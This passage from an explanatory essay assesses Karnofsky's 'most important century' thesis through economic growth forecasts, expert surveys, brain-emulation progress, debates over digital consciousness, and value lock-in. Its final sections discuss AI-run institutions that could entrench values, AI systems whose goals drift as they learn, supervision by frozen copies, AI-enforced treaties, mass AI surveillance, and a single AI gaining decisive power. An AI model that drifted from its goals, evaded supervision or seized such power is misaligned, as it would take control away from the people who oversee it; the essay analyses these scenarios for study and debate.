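Automating these industries wouldn't by itself produce digital people either. Karnofsky says AI would also need to speed up neuroscience or find some other way to create them. He admits he hasn't shown in detail how AI could avoid all these bottlenecks, and that his confidence comes partly from many conversations and his sense of who was well informed. His reply greatly shortens the list of tasks AI must automate, but no one has yet shown that AI could do all of them.

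AI may be dangerous even without full automation. Jones argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but could bring its risks forward, because breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone could use AI that is superhuman at programming but little else to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Karnofsky's hypothesis covers catastrophes as well as successes, so partial automation could still make this century decisive, though probably not through explosive growth.

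## What mainstream economists project instead

Most economists don't expect explosive economic growth. American government forecasters project growth of about 2 or 3% a year. Economists surveyed in 2025 and 2026 gave a median forecast below 4% even when asked to assume that AI would soon surpass people at most tasks.

### How official projections work

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes non-partisan forecasts for the US Congress, starts from potential output, the most that the economy can sustainably produce. As Betz (2025), in *CBO's Economic Forecast*, explains, the estimate depends mainly on the potential labour force, the services of the capital stock (buildings, machines and software) and total factor productivity. CBO combines these in a model of the type that the economist Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s. The textbook version is

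growth of output = growth of productivity + a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour

where a is capital's share of income, about one-third. If productivity grows by 1% a year, capital by 1.8% and labour by 0.3%, output grows by 1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 1.8%.

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that US economic growth will average 1.8% a year from 2027 to 2036. The forecast includes a productivity gain from generative AI in 2027 and 2028, but lower immigration and the fading effect of a 2025 budget law offset it. The White House's *The Year in Review and the Years Ahead* (2026) projects faster growth, at 3.0% a year over the administration's eleven-year budget window.

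Like the projections Davidson examined, this method can't produce explosive growth, because higher output doesn't lead to more workers or ideas. The labour force depends on population forecasts. For long-run productivity, CBO takes a weighted average of the last 25 years of growth and adjusts it for policies or economic changes that differ a lot from that period. Higher output does pay for more capital, but capital alone has diminishing returns. Doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. The formula would give steady growth of 30% a year only if a forecaster assumed productivity growth of about 20% a year.

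This method is sensible for a ten-year budget forecast because growth has been steady for so long, but it rules out by assumption the feedback loop that Karnofsky's argument is about.

### Asking economists about advanced AI

Davidson discounted an older survey of economists because it hadn't mentioned advanced AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that described advanced AI in detail before asking about growth. Open Philanthropy paid for the study. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work in the AI industry, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

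Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by 2030:

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
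- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Autonomous researchers do years of research in months or even days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The scenarios described what AI could do, and counted an ability only if AI was as cheap and reliable as people. Respondents had to judge how quickly anyone would use it. The rapid scenario comes close to Karnofsky's PASTA, although its AI surpasses people at "most" tasks rather than doing everything they do.

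On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecast for annual US GDP growth, with the industry and policy respondents combined as "AI experts". The figures for 2030 and 2050 are averages over the preceding five years.

| Group | 2030, overall | 2050, overall | 2030, if rapid | 2050, if rapid |
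|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is higher than most official and private forecasts. Of the nine that Karger and colleagues looked at for 2025 to 2029, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The two that extended to the late 2040s were for 1.3% and 1.6%. So economists seem to expect AI to speed up growth, but not by much.

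In their written explanations, the economists mostly cited delays. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to affect productivity, and power plants, chips and data centres take years to build. Many also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations and lower immigration. Some thought rapid progress could itself reduce GDP by causing unrest or leading many people to stop working. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI would account for roughly half of that fall, or about ten million jobs.

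In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the most optimistic fifth of respondents expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh such problems. A few doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure in that world, or that the United States would still exist.

### What the experts disagree about

The median forecasts come with a lot of uncertainty. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the typical economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7%. The equivalent range for AI experts was 2.3% to 9.3%.

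Karger and colleagues then asked where the variation in economists' forecasts came from. For growth in 2030, they divided it into four parts:

- 78.7% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- 16.1% was disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario.
- 4.9% was each economist's uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% was disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios were.

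Economists disagree with one another almost entirely about what advanced AI would do to the economy, rather than about whether it will arrive. Tom Cunningham argued the opposite in 2025.

The economists' own forecasts help explain why. Their medians for 2030 were 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one. Weighting these by the probabilities gives

0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

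Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28%, at the expense of the moderate scenario, would add only 0.1 percentage points to the growth forecast. Someone who expects AI to affect growth this little can completely revise their view of how fast AI will progress with little effect on their growth forecast.

This finding may not apply to the wider debate. Two people who both imagined "rapid" progress may have pictured different machines, and the researchers would have counted any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was small because most respondents who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics. They also admit that the survey may have missed people with the most extreme views of AI.

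Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of especially well-known ones. The survey also displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards it. Still, Davidson's complaint about the older survey does little to explain the low forecasts in this one. These economists read a description of AI doing years of research in days, and most still didn't predict growth close to 30%.

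A later survey found somewhat higher expectations. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July 2026, the median expert expected rich countries to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. Multiplying that one-in-ten chance by the 14% chance the economists gave to rapid progress yields about a 1.4% chance of double-digit growth by this route. This figure is rough because the two panels differ, and it is a minimum because very capable AI could also arrive after 2030.

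### The American economy in 2050

The gap between these rates is larger than it sounds. Karger and colleagues calculate that American GDP would be $43.7 trillion in 2050 under the economists' overall forecast. That implies an inflation-adjusted GDP of about $23.6 trillion in 2025, which the table uses as its starting point.

| Yearly growth from 2025 | Time to double | Size in 2050 compared with 2025 | GDP in 2050 |
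|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 28 years | 1.9 times | $44 trillion |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 2.4 times | $56 trillion |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 times | $16,600 trillion |
| 2.5% until 2040, then 30% | – | 20 times | $470 trillion |

(Karger and colleagues get $54.7 trillion for the rapid scenario because growth begins at 3.3% and rises slowly.)

An extra percentage point of growth makes the economy about a quarter larger, which is roughly how much it has grown since 2016. Growth of 30% makes it about 300 times larger than growth of 3.5% does. Even if explosive growth began only in 2040, the economy would be more than eight times as big as in the economists' rapid scenario.

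A median forecast doesn't show how likely the extreme outcomes are. Someone who gives explosive growth a 5% chance can still have a median growth forecast of 2.5%. But few of the economists seem to think explosive growth is as likely as Karnofsky's argument requires.

### From Acemoglu to GATE

Published models differ even more than the survey's respondents. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost it will save on them. With round numbers close to his, if 5% of the economy becomes 14% cheaper over ten years, productivity rises by

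0.05 × 0.14 = 0.7%

or 0.07% a year. He kept the first number small because he thought AI couldn't yet do most of the exposed tasks reliably, or that those tasks weren't worth much.

Other economists soon got larger results from broadly similar reasoning. Karger and colleagues report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and that a team led by Francesco Filippucci put it at 0.25 to 0.6. But in 2025 the Penn Wharton Budget Model put the long-run gain below 0.04. All of these estimates cover AI that makes existing work cheaper, not AI that invents things. Aghion and Bunel note that the gains they estimate would probably be temporary unless AI also automated the production of ideas.

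GATE, a model the research group Epoch AI released in 2025, allows for much faster growth. In the model, investors pay for chips and better software, which give AI more effective computing power. This lets AI do a larger share of all tasks, which raises output, and investors put part of the extra output into more chips. If AI can eventually do nearly all tasks, the model can produce growth of more than 30% a year.

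The formula that CBO uses explains the difference. As machines take over workers' jobs, capital's share, a, rises towards 1 and the diminishing returns to capital disappear. In GATE, this can happen as AI improves, while Acemoglu fixes the affected share of tasks in advance.

Either assumption could be wrong. Acemoglu's estimate covers one decade and the AI he expected in it, so we can learn little from it about AI that could run a laboratory. GATE assumes that enough computing power will eventually automate the work, and it leaves out many of the delays that the surveyed economists worry about. Which model is more accurate depends largely on how many tasks still require people and for how long, which is again the problem of bottlenecks.

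### Growth so far

American productivity has improved recently, but the figures vary. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 3.6%, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). By December the official figure was 4.9%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the gain over a whole year lower, at 2.1%, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.2% in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *Business Cycle Indicators for October* (2026).

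It isn't clear how much of the recent pickup in productivity comes from AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) at the Federal Reserve conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Most firms use AI little or not at all. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, the Chinese journalist 冯 (2026) quotes two economists who disagree. Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, rather than the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD sees no AI miracle, and calculates that total factor productivity has been falling in 2026.

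One year of strong growth would not settle the question, because CBO gives a two-thirds chance that growth in 2026 will be between 0.5% and 3.9%, a range that includes the economists' forecast for rapid AI progress. Several years of growth above 5% would be hard to explain without AI. Karnofsky could still be right after several more years at 2%, however, because in models with bottlenecks most of the growth comes when automation is nearly complete.

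Investment might give an earlier sign, since companies have to build the machines before using them. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle made $448 billion of capital investments in 2025, equal to about 1.5% of American GDP. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that, at 2023 prices, growth of 30% would require investing about a fifth of output in AI. Investment itself counts towards GDP, so a building boom can raise growth for a while even if the data centres turn out to be useless.

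### Interest rates as a test

Financial markets offer another test. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Economists write this as

r = ρ + θg

where r is the real interest rate (after inflation), ρ is how impatient people are, g is the growth of consumption per person, and θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, growth of 1.5% implies a real rate of 2.5%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise the rate, because nobody saves for a year they don't expect to see.

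In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (later one of Karger's co-authors) and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that markets did not expect transformative AI soon. Interest rates still don't appear to reflect expectations of explosive growth. CBO puts the yield on ten-year government bonds at 4.1% in late 2025 and expects inflation to fall to about 2%, implying a real rate of roughly 2%.

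The test works well against confident forecasts of an explosion within a decade, but much less well against forecasts that give one only a modest probability. If there is a 10% chance that everyone will be so rich in ten years that an extra $100 is almost worthless, investors should pay at most about 10% less for a bond that pays $100 then. That discount raises the bond's yearly return by about one percentage point. On a thirty-year bond, even a 50% chance adds no more than about 2.3 points.

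To detect effects of that size, we would need to know what interest rates would have been without AI, and other things affect them too. CBO expects rates to stay above their average of the past decade partly because the government owes more. Karnofsky's forecast also runs to 2100, long after most of today's bonds will have been repaid.

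## Digital people: copied minds and what they would change

Even if the economists are right about GDP, digital people could still make this the most important century by changing who runs the world. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person. The simulated person lives in a virtual environment and reacts to virtual hunger, weather or an inbox just as the original would.

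A digital person could work for an ordinary company from a virtual office, sending real emails, appearing on video calls, or controlling a robot when a job required physical work. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* compares this to knowing someone you never meet in person.

Karnofsky uses "digital people" for any digital beings that matter morally as people do and are at least as skilful. Mind uploads, which are simulations of scanned human brains, are the easiest kind to imagine. But he thinks it reasonably likely that digital people will be quite different from today's humans by the time they are possible, or soon after.

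*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model an emulation only if it produces the same behaviour as the brain through the same internal causes, while a simulation only has to match the behaviour. Today's AI models aren't simulated brains, though a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, the language model would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

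### What copying and speed would do

Suppose a company employs one digital expert in battery chemistry. It makes 1,000 copies of her and runs each at ten times human speed for a year. Together they do

1,000 × 10 = 10,000 years of work

The company could get the same total from 10,000 human chemists. But each copy lives through ten years in that time, so she can also finish a line of thought that would take a human a decade.

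Progress would probably be smaller than the total suggests, because the copies start with the same knowledge and the same blind spots. If λ, the measure of how much extra researchers help, is 0.5, then 1,000 copies make progress only about 32 times as fast as one. With the tenfold speed-up, they achieve in a year what would have taken the original about 316 years. Experiments also take as long as before, so waiting for batteries to wear out could become the bottleneck.

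Karnofsky suggests that digital people might run thousands or even millions of times faster than humans. They could also make temporary copies of themselves. Someone learning a skill could have hundreds of copies each try a different method, keep the copy that learned best, and let the others retire to a pleasant virtual life, run at a slow speed that uses little computing power.

Copying could help social science even more by letting researchers compare two versions of the same person. To learn whether meditation helps, someone could make a copy who meditates for several years, perhaps running at a faster speed. Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a larger experiment, in which researchers pay New Yorkers to make copies of themselves who move to Chicago. Any copy who regretted the move could replace itself with a copy of the version that had stayed. People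 could also test themselves for prejudice by having copies hear the same argument from speakers who appeared to be of different races.

Comparing copies of the same person would remove the differences between people that make such studies hard today. Luck would still affect the results, since one copy's life might go differently just because it happened to make a good friend. Researchers would still need several copies of each person, and many different people, to learn what works in general.

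Whoever controlled the virtual environment would control what the people in it experienced. The controller could abolish disease and make it impossible for one person to hit another, but could also copy someone without consent and force the copies to work. A ruler might also make a society permanent, for example by resetting the whole community to an earlier state.

Digital people could live wherever computers can run, and they could run more slowly during long journeys through space. At 12% of the speed of light, a trip to the nearest star takes about 35 years, but a passenger running at a thousandth of human speed would experience it as about 13 days.

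### How close researchers are to simulating a brain

Karnofsky lists four steps to uploading a mind. Neuroscientists must observe the key details of what a brain does, programmers must turn them into software, a computer must run it, and the simulated brain must have a virtual body and surroundings. He guessed that the first step was the hard one, and that still seems right in 2026.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Models so far |
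|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | all of it | basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 167,000, with nerve cord | all of it | whole brain, with very simple neurons |
| Mouse | 70 million | about 0.2% of the brain | parts of the brain, such as 50,000 neurons involved in vision |
| Human | 86 billion | about one cubic millimetre, mostly unchecked | every neuron, with largely guessed wiring |

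To map the wiring, researchers slice a dead brain very thinly, photograph the slices and trace each neuron through them. The largest complete map so far is of a male fruit fly, and MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the work at the equivalent of 44 years of human labour. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. Recent brain maps of small animals have cost roughly $100 per neuron, and at that price mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion.

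Researchers also need recordings from living brains, because wiring alone doesn't show how each neuron behaves. Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm, the best recordings capture about half. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult, so researchers would have to infer how neurons behave from their structure and chemistry, which is still unsolved.

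Brain scans of living people are much too coarse to replace these recordings. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people. The model might predict brain activity well, but it would be a simulation rather than an emulation because the scans can't pick out single neurons.

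Simple brain models have done better than one might expect. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 model of the fly brain that gave every neuron the same electrical properties and based the strength of each connection on the wiring map. The map doesn't show how strong or fast a connection is. Yet when researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, the resulting activity was reasonably close to that of real flies.

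The fourth step, giving the brain a body, has begun with flies. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a virtual body in March 2026. The virtual fly walks and grooms itself, but it can't form memories. Demos of other virtual flies spread online in September, including one that plays the video game Beat Saber. Mineault concludes that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demos he could check didn't run a full loop from sensing to movement. The Beat Saber fly barely uses its vision and can play only one track.

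Computing power is less of an obstacle than data, but simulating a human brain still takes a lot of computation. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) reports that researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of normal speed. Schons estimates that simulating one human brain would take 20,000 better chips and would still be slow, because the chips spend most of their time moving data.

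On that estimate, running the 1,000 battery chemists at ten times human speed would take at least 200 million chips. Karnofsky relied on a much lower estimate, for the computing power needed to match what a brain does without copying each neuron. It implies that the same workforce would need about $1 billion of hardware at 2021 prices. But the high-end estimate in the report he used is ten million times larger, so the cost of digital workers is highly uncertain.

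Schons thinks an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. He suggests the 2030s for a mouse and the late 2040s for a human, but says the human date could be off by 20 to 50 years. He also expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals and to lack any one person's memories or personality. A generic human emulation would be a great scientific achievement, but it couldn't replace the battery chemist, because her value lies in what she has learned.

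### Why Karnofsky expects AI to come first

Karnofsky agrees that neuroscience is nowhere near mind uploading. He thinks digital people could still arrive within decades because advanced AI might do the missing research.

AI has already made one part of this work much cheaper. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost $7–21 billion. Schons now thinks a complete map is possible in about five years for $100 million. One reason is Google's PATHFINDER, an AI tool that reduces the human checking by a factor of about 80. Better ways of enlarging and colouring brain tissue also help.

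Schons doubts that AI can speed up the whole process this much. The process has dozens of interdependent steps, and in many of them chemistry and physics limit how fast tissue can be handled. This is another case of the bottleneck problem. AI that could run a laboratory would remove some of these delays, but perhaps not enough to produce digital people soon after PASTA.

### Would digital people be conscious?

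Karnofsky thinks a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious in the same way that humans are. He gives two arguments. One, which he adapts from the philosopher David Chalmers, imagines replacing a brain bit by bit:

1. Replace one of your neurons with an electronic device that responds to every signal exactly as the neuron did. You behave as before.
2. Replace all the others, one at a time. You still behave as before.
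3. If your experience had faded along the way, you would have noticed, and you might have said so. But your behaviour hasn't changed, so it didn't fade.
4. Now take the devices out of your head and connect them to a virtual body. You have become a digital person.

The other argument is a thought experiment in which you talk to your own digital copy. The copy insists that it is conscious, even after you prove that it is software. It has the same facts as you and reasons the same way, so Karnofsky asks what rational basis you could have for thinking it is wrong.

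*Digital people* (Long, 2022) presents the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's objection to the replacement argument. Godfrey-Smith holds that the brain's fine chemical details are essential to how it works, so a silicon device couldn't simply take a neuron's place. Researchers don't yet know which details matter, and a model might also have to include hormones or cells other than neurons. If a computer could reproduce all of these, the objection would mean only that a brain is harder to simulate. But some philosophers, such as John Searle, think that even a perfect simulation would lack the brain's power to cause experience, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

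The third step is also open to doubt. The thought experiment stipulates that behaviour can't change, so you would say that everything felt normal whether or not it did. Karnofsky's reply depends on his view that consciousness is what causes people to say they are conscious. If that is right, a device that produces the same statements through the same process should also be conscious. Someone who thinks experience could fade without affecting what we say has no reason to accept the conclusion.

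The argument from the copy's insistence that it's conscious has a similar weakness. A language model can output the claim that it's conscious because it was trained on the words of people who say they are, and few would treat that as proof. The same claim from a copy of your brain would be much better evidence, since the copy would reach it the same way you do. But the copy would make the claim even if Searle were right. Dismissing the copy would be hard to justify, which is a good reason to treat it carefully, but the argument doesn't establish that the copy feels anything.

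Karnofsky also cites a survey in which 56.5% of philosophers accepted physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. He expects most of them to agree with him about simulations, but says this is only his impression of the field. Searle thought that physical biology produces the mind, but still rejected the idea that a program could be conscious.

Much of the argument holds even if digital people aren't conscious. They could still do research, outnumber humans and decide what happens to humanity. They would also believe they were conscious, and might set up lasting societies to protect what they valued. Karnofsky accepts that less would be at stake, because the experiences of vast numbers of digital people wouldn't count. The first meaning of "most important century", that humans stop being the main force in the world, doesn't depend on consciousness.

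### Hanson's *The Age of Em*

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson argues that copying would drive down the wages of simulated brains, or "ems". Suppose a digital worker costs $20,000 a year to run and a job pays $100,000. Anyone who makes another copy to do that job gains $80,000 a year, so people keep making copies until the job pays only about $20,000. If computers get cheaper, wages fall further. The workers needn't go hungry, because virtual food costs almost nothing, but they have to keep earning to pay for the computers they run on. Biological humans couldn't live on such wages and would need investments or other support.

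A rule in Karnofsky's scenario might slow this down by requiring anyone who creates a digital person to pay in advance to run them until at least 100 years after the original's birth. For a copy of a 30-year-old, that would be 70 years at $20,000 a year, or $1.4 million before interest. But competition could still push wages down to this higher cost of a copy, and a country without the rule would have much cheaper workers.

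Karnofsky doesn't expect a real world of digital people to look much like Hanson's. One large difference is in the order of events, since Hanson assumes that brain emulation arrives before other AI that can do most human work. If AI comes first and can do a $20,000 job for $1,000, wages fall towards $1,000, and a digital person can't earn enough to keep running.

### Does the argument still need digital people?

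Companies can already run as many copies of an AI model as they have chips for, and put them to work in teams. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, without simulating any brains. The economic part of Karnofsky's argument therefore doesn't need digital people. It never strictly did, since he wrote that AI could lead to "digital people or similarly significant technology". He also used digital people to help readers imagine how productive advanced AI might be, but real AI systems are now better examples.

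Today's models are a poor substitute for digital people in other ways. An imitation of someone, like the model trained on a diary, can't show how that person would have responded to meditation or a move to Chicago. How much a galaxy-wide civilization would matter also depends partly on whether anyone in it is conscious.

In a footnote to the FAQ, Karnofsky considers a future in which the skilled AI systems have no experiences, and a separate group of digital beings has experiences but few skills. He thinks most of what he wrote about digital people would apply to the two groups together. That seems right for economic growth and settling space, but it is less reassuring for the beings who can suffer, since they would depend entirely on how the AI systems treated them.

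## Whether this century's outcome could be made permanent

Every ruler and every ruling idea so far has eventually given way to another. If this turnover continues even after digital people or AI systems come to run the world, the effects of this century will fade too. The more ambitious meaning of "most important century" therefore depends on lock-in, which Karnofsky thinks could plausibly keep the same rulers or values in place for billions of years.

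*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines lock-in more broadly, as the moment when some important feature of the long-run future goes from quite uncertain to much less uncertain. Human extinction counts, for example. The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) and gives the example of either the United States or China coming to dominate the world. The winner's government might later change a great deal, but the country's victory could still affect how good the future is.

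### Why societies have kept changing

Karnofsky lists five things that have stopped people from freezing a society as it is, and explains how technology could weaken each of them:

- **Ageing and death.** Rulers die, and a lot changes when power passes to someone else. Digital people need not die, and medicine might stop biological people from ageing.
- **Population turnover.** New generations bring new values. If nobody dies and an area is already full, there may be no new generation.
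- **Weak control.** No government can watch everything. Whoever controls the server that runs a virtual society can, and a ruler could make copies of themselves to enforce the rules.
- **Natural events.** Changes in climate and shortages of resources disrupt societies. Digital people need few resources, and better technology could prevent most disasters.
- **The search for improvement.** Most governments today want to make life better, rather than keep it as it is. Once there is little left to improve, more of them might want to stop.

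It's hard to say how much each of these has mattered. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that the death of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only about four years longer without ageing. Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly.

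So a ruler would have to control what people want as well as live a long time. MacAskill thinks this could become possible. If rulers could design the next generation's preferences, they wouldn't need to watch for rebels, because everyone would support them. People might also alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, might choose to make their faith immune to any evidence. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This might not have worked well, because copies of a human could come into conflict if each one cared most about its own happiness, as Finnveden and colleagues note.

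### How copies can protect a record

A society that wanted to stay the same for a million years would first need an accurate record of what it had decided to preserve. Digital error correction makes such a record fairly easy to keep.

Suppose a society stores its constitution on several computers. Each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, whatever happens to the others. At the end of the year, the computers compare their copies and overwrite any that disagree with the majority. With three copies, the society loses the original only if at least two go bad in the same year. The chance of that is

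3 × 0.01<sup>2</sup> × 0.99 + 0.01<sup>3</sup> ≈ 0.0003

This assumes the worst case, in which all the corrupted copies contain the same error and so can form a majority. Adding copies reduces the risk very quickly.

| Copies | Chance of losing the record in a year | Chance of losing it within a million years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | practically certain |
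| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | practically certain |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 1.2% |
| 21 | 1 in 31 quadrillion | 1 in 31 billion |

Without the yearly repairs, each copy would have an even chance of being corrupt after 69 years, and the majority would be no more reliable than a coin toss. Finnveden also points out that error correction can't recover data from a magnetic hard drive that has lost all its magnetism. Someone would have to keep moving the record to new hardware.

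The calculation also assumes that the copies fail independently. With a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that destroyed all 21 copies at once, the society would have a 63% chance of losing its record within a million years. The copies would therefore have to be far apart, on different continents and eventually around different stars.

### What AI would add

Once the writers of a text such as the Bible or a constitution are dead, no one can ask them how it applies to situations they never imagined, even if the text is perfectly preserved. Finnveden and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would solve this problem. A society could store an emulation of one of its founders, or an AI that had learned in detail what the founders wanted, and start up an unchanged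 copy to consult whenever a dispute arose. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

Finnveden and colleagues make three claims about a world that has AGI:

1. People could preserve very detailed descriptions of their values without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, they could build AI-based institutions that would pursue those values competently and faithfully until something outside stopped them, or until the values themselves called for an end.
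3. If most of the leading powers jointly founded such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

These claims are about what is possible, and they give little evidence of how likely anyone is to do it. Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments for preserving information and resisting attack solid, but are less sure that AI systems would stay faithful. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years. The report grew partly out of notes that Riedel wrote at Open Philanthropy, and Finnveden worked there when it came out, so it isn't an independent check on Karnofsky's essays.

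Their second claim is the hardest to defend. An AI has to keep learning to be useful, and what it learns might change its goals. Error correction can't prevent this, because the computer isn't malfunctioning. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, thoroughly tested state, and have unchanged copies supervise those that had learned more. For an important decision, it could start many copies, present the evidence to each in a different order, and check whether they reached the same conclusion.

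Majority voting would correct random drift, but not errors that the copies share. A clever but mistaken argument that persuaded one copy might well persuade all 21. Finnveden and colleagues reply that a cautious institution could avoid troublesome arguments, if necessary by stopping all progress in philosophy, or even in technology. But the institution would have to recognise a dangerous argument before understanding it. A society that stopped developing technology too early might also be unable to leave Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

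The institution would also need AI systems that shared its goals from the start, and nobody yet knows how to build them reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think this would be easier than the usual alignment problem, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution, able to ban competitors' systems, could use slow and expensive safety methods.

The institution could also afford to watch everyone. In 2022, chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, one AI guard for each of eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. If computing became 100 times cheaper, the cost would fall to $7 trillion a year. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution kept others from building extremely destructive weapons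 or escaping into space.

### Hanson's objection about competition

A government with complete control at home can still be attacked from outside. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war. Hanson expects this kind of competition to continue, and said on The Not Unreasonable Podcast that it will mostly "remain strong". In his reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that immortal beings could easily go on competing, as bacteria do. He thinks a permanent takeover would need something like a single AI that suddenly became far more powerful than everyone else, which he doubts will happen. He adds that even a ruler of the whole Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years.

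The point about aliens weakens the hypothesis only slightly, because values that lasted a billion years would still have shaped ten million centuries. Competition on Earth is a bigger problem. Karnofsky concedes that technology is less likely to remove competition than to remove death or natural disasters, but he describes three ways competition might end.

One possibility is that whoever develops PASTA first wins. Karnofsky suggests that a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of technological progress. For three months to equal 300 years, research would have to go 1,200 times as fast as it does today. With the tenfold speed-up in AI research that Chan and colleagues calculated, a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. That might still be decisive in a war, and MacAskill argues that a small lead would grow if progress kept accelerating. But the bottlenecks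 that slow growth would also give competitors time to catch up.

Alternatively, the major powers might divide the galaxy by treaty. Countries have often broken treaties, but MacAskill thinks AI could enforce one. Each side would build all its military and police systems to obey the agreement, and inspect the other side's to make sure they did too. This would require a far better understanding of AI systems' goals than anyone has today, and a way to verify that neither side was hiding an army.

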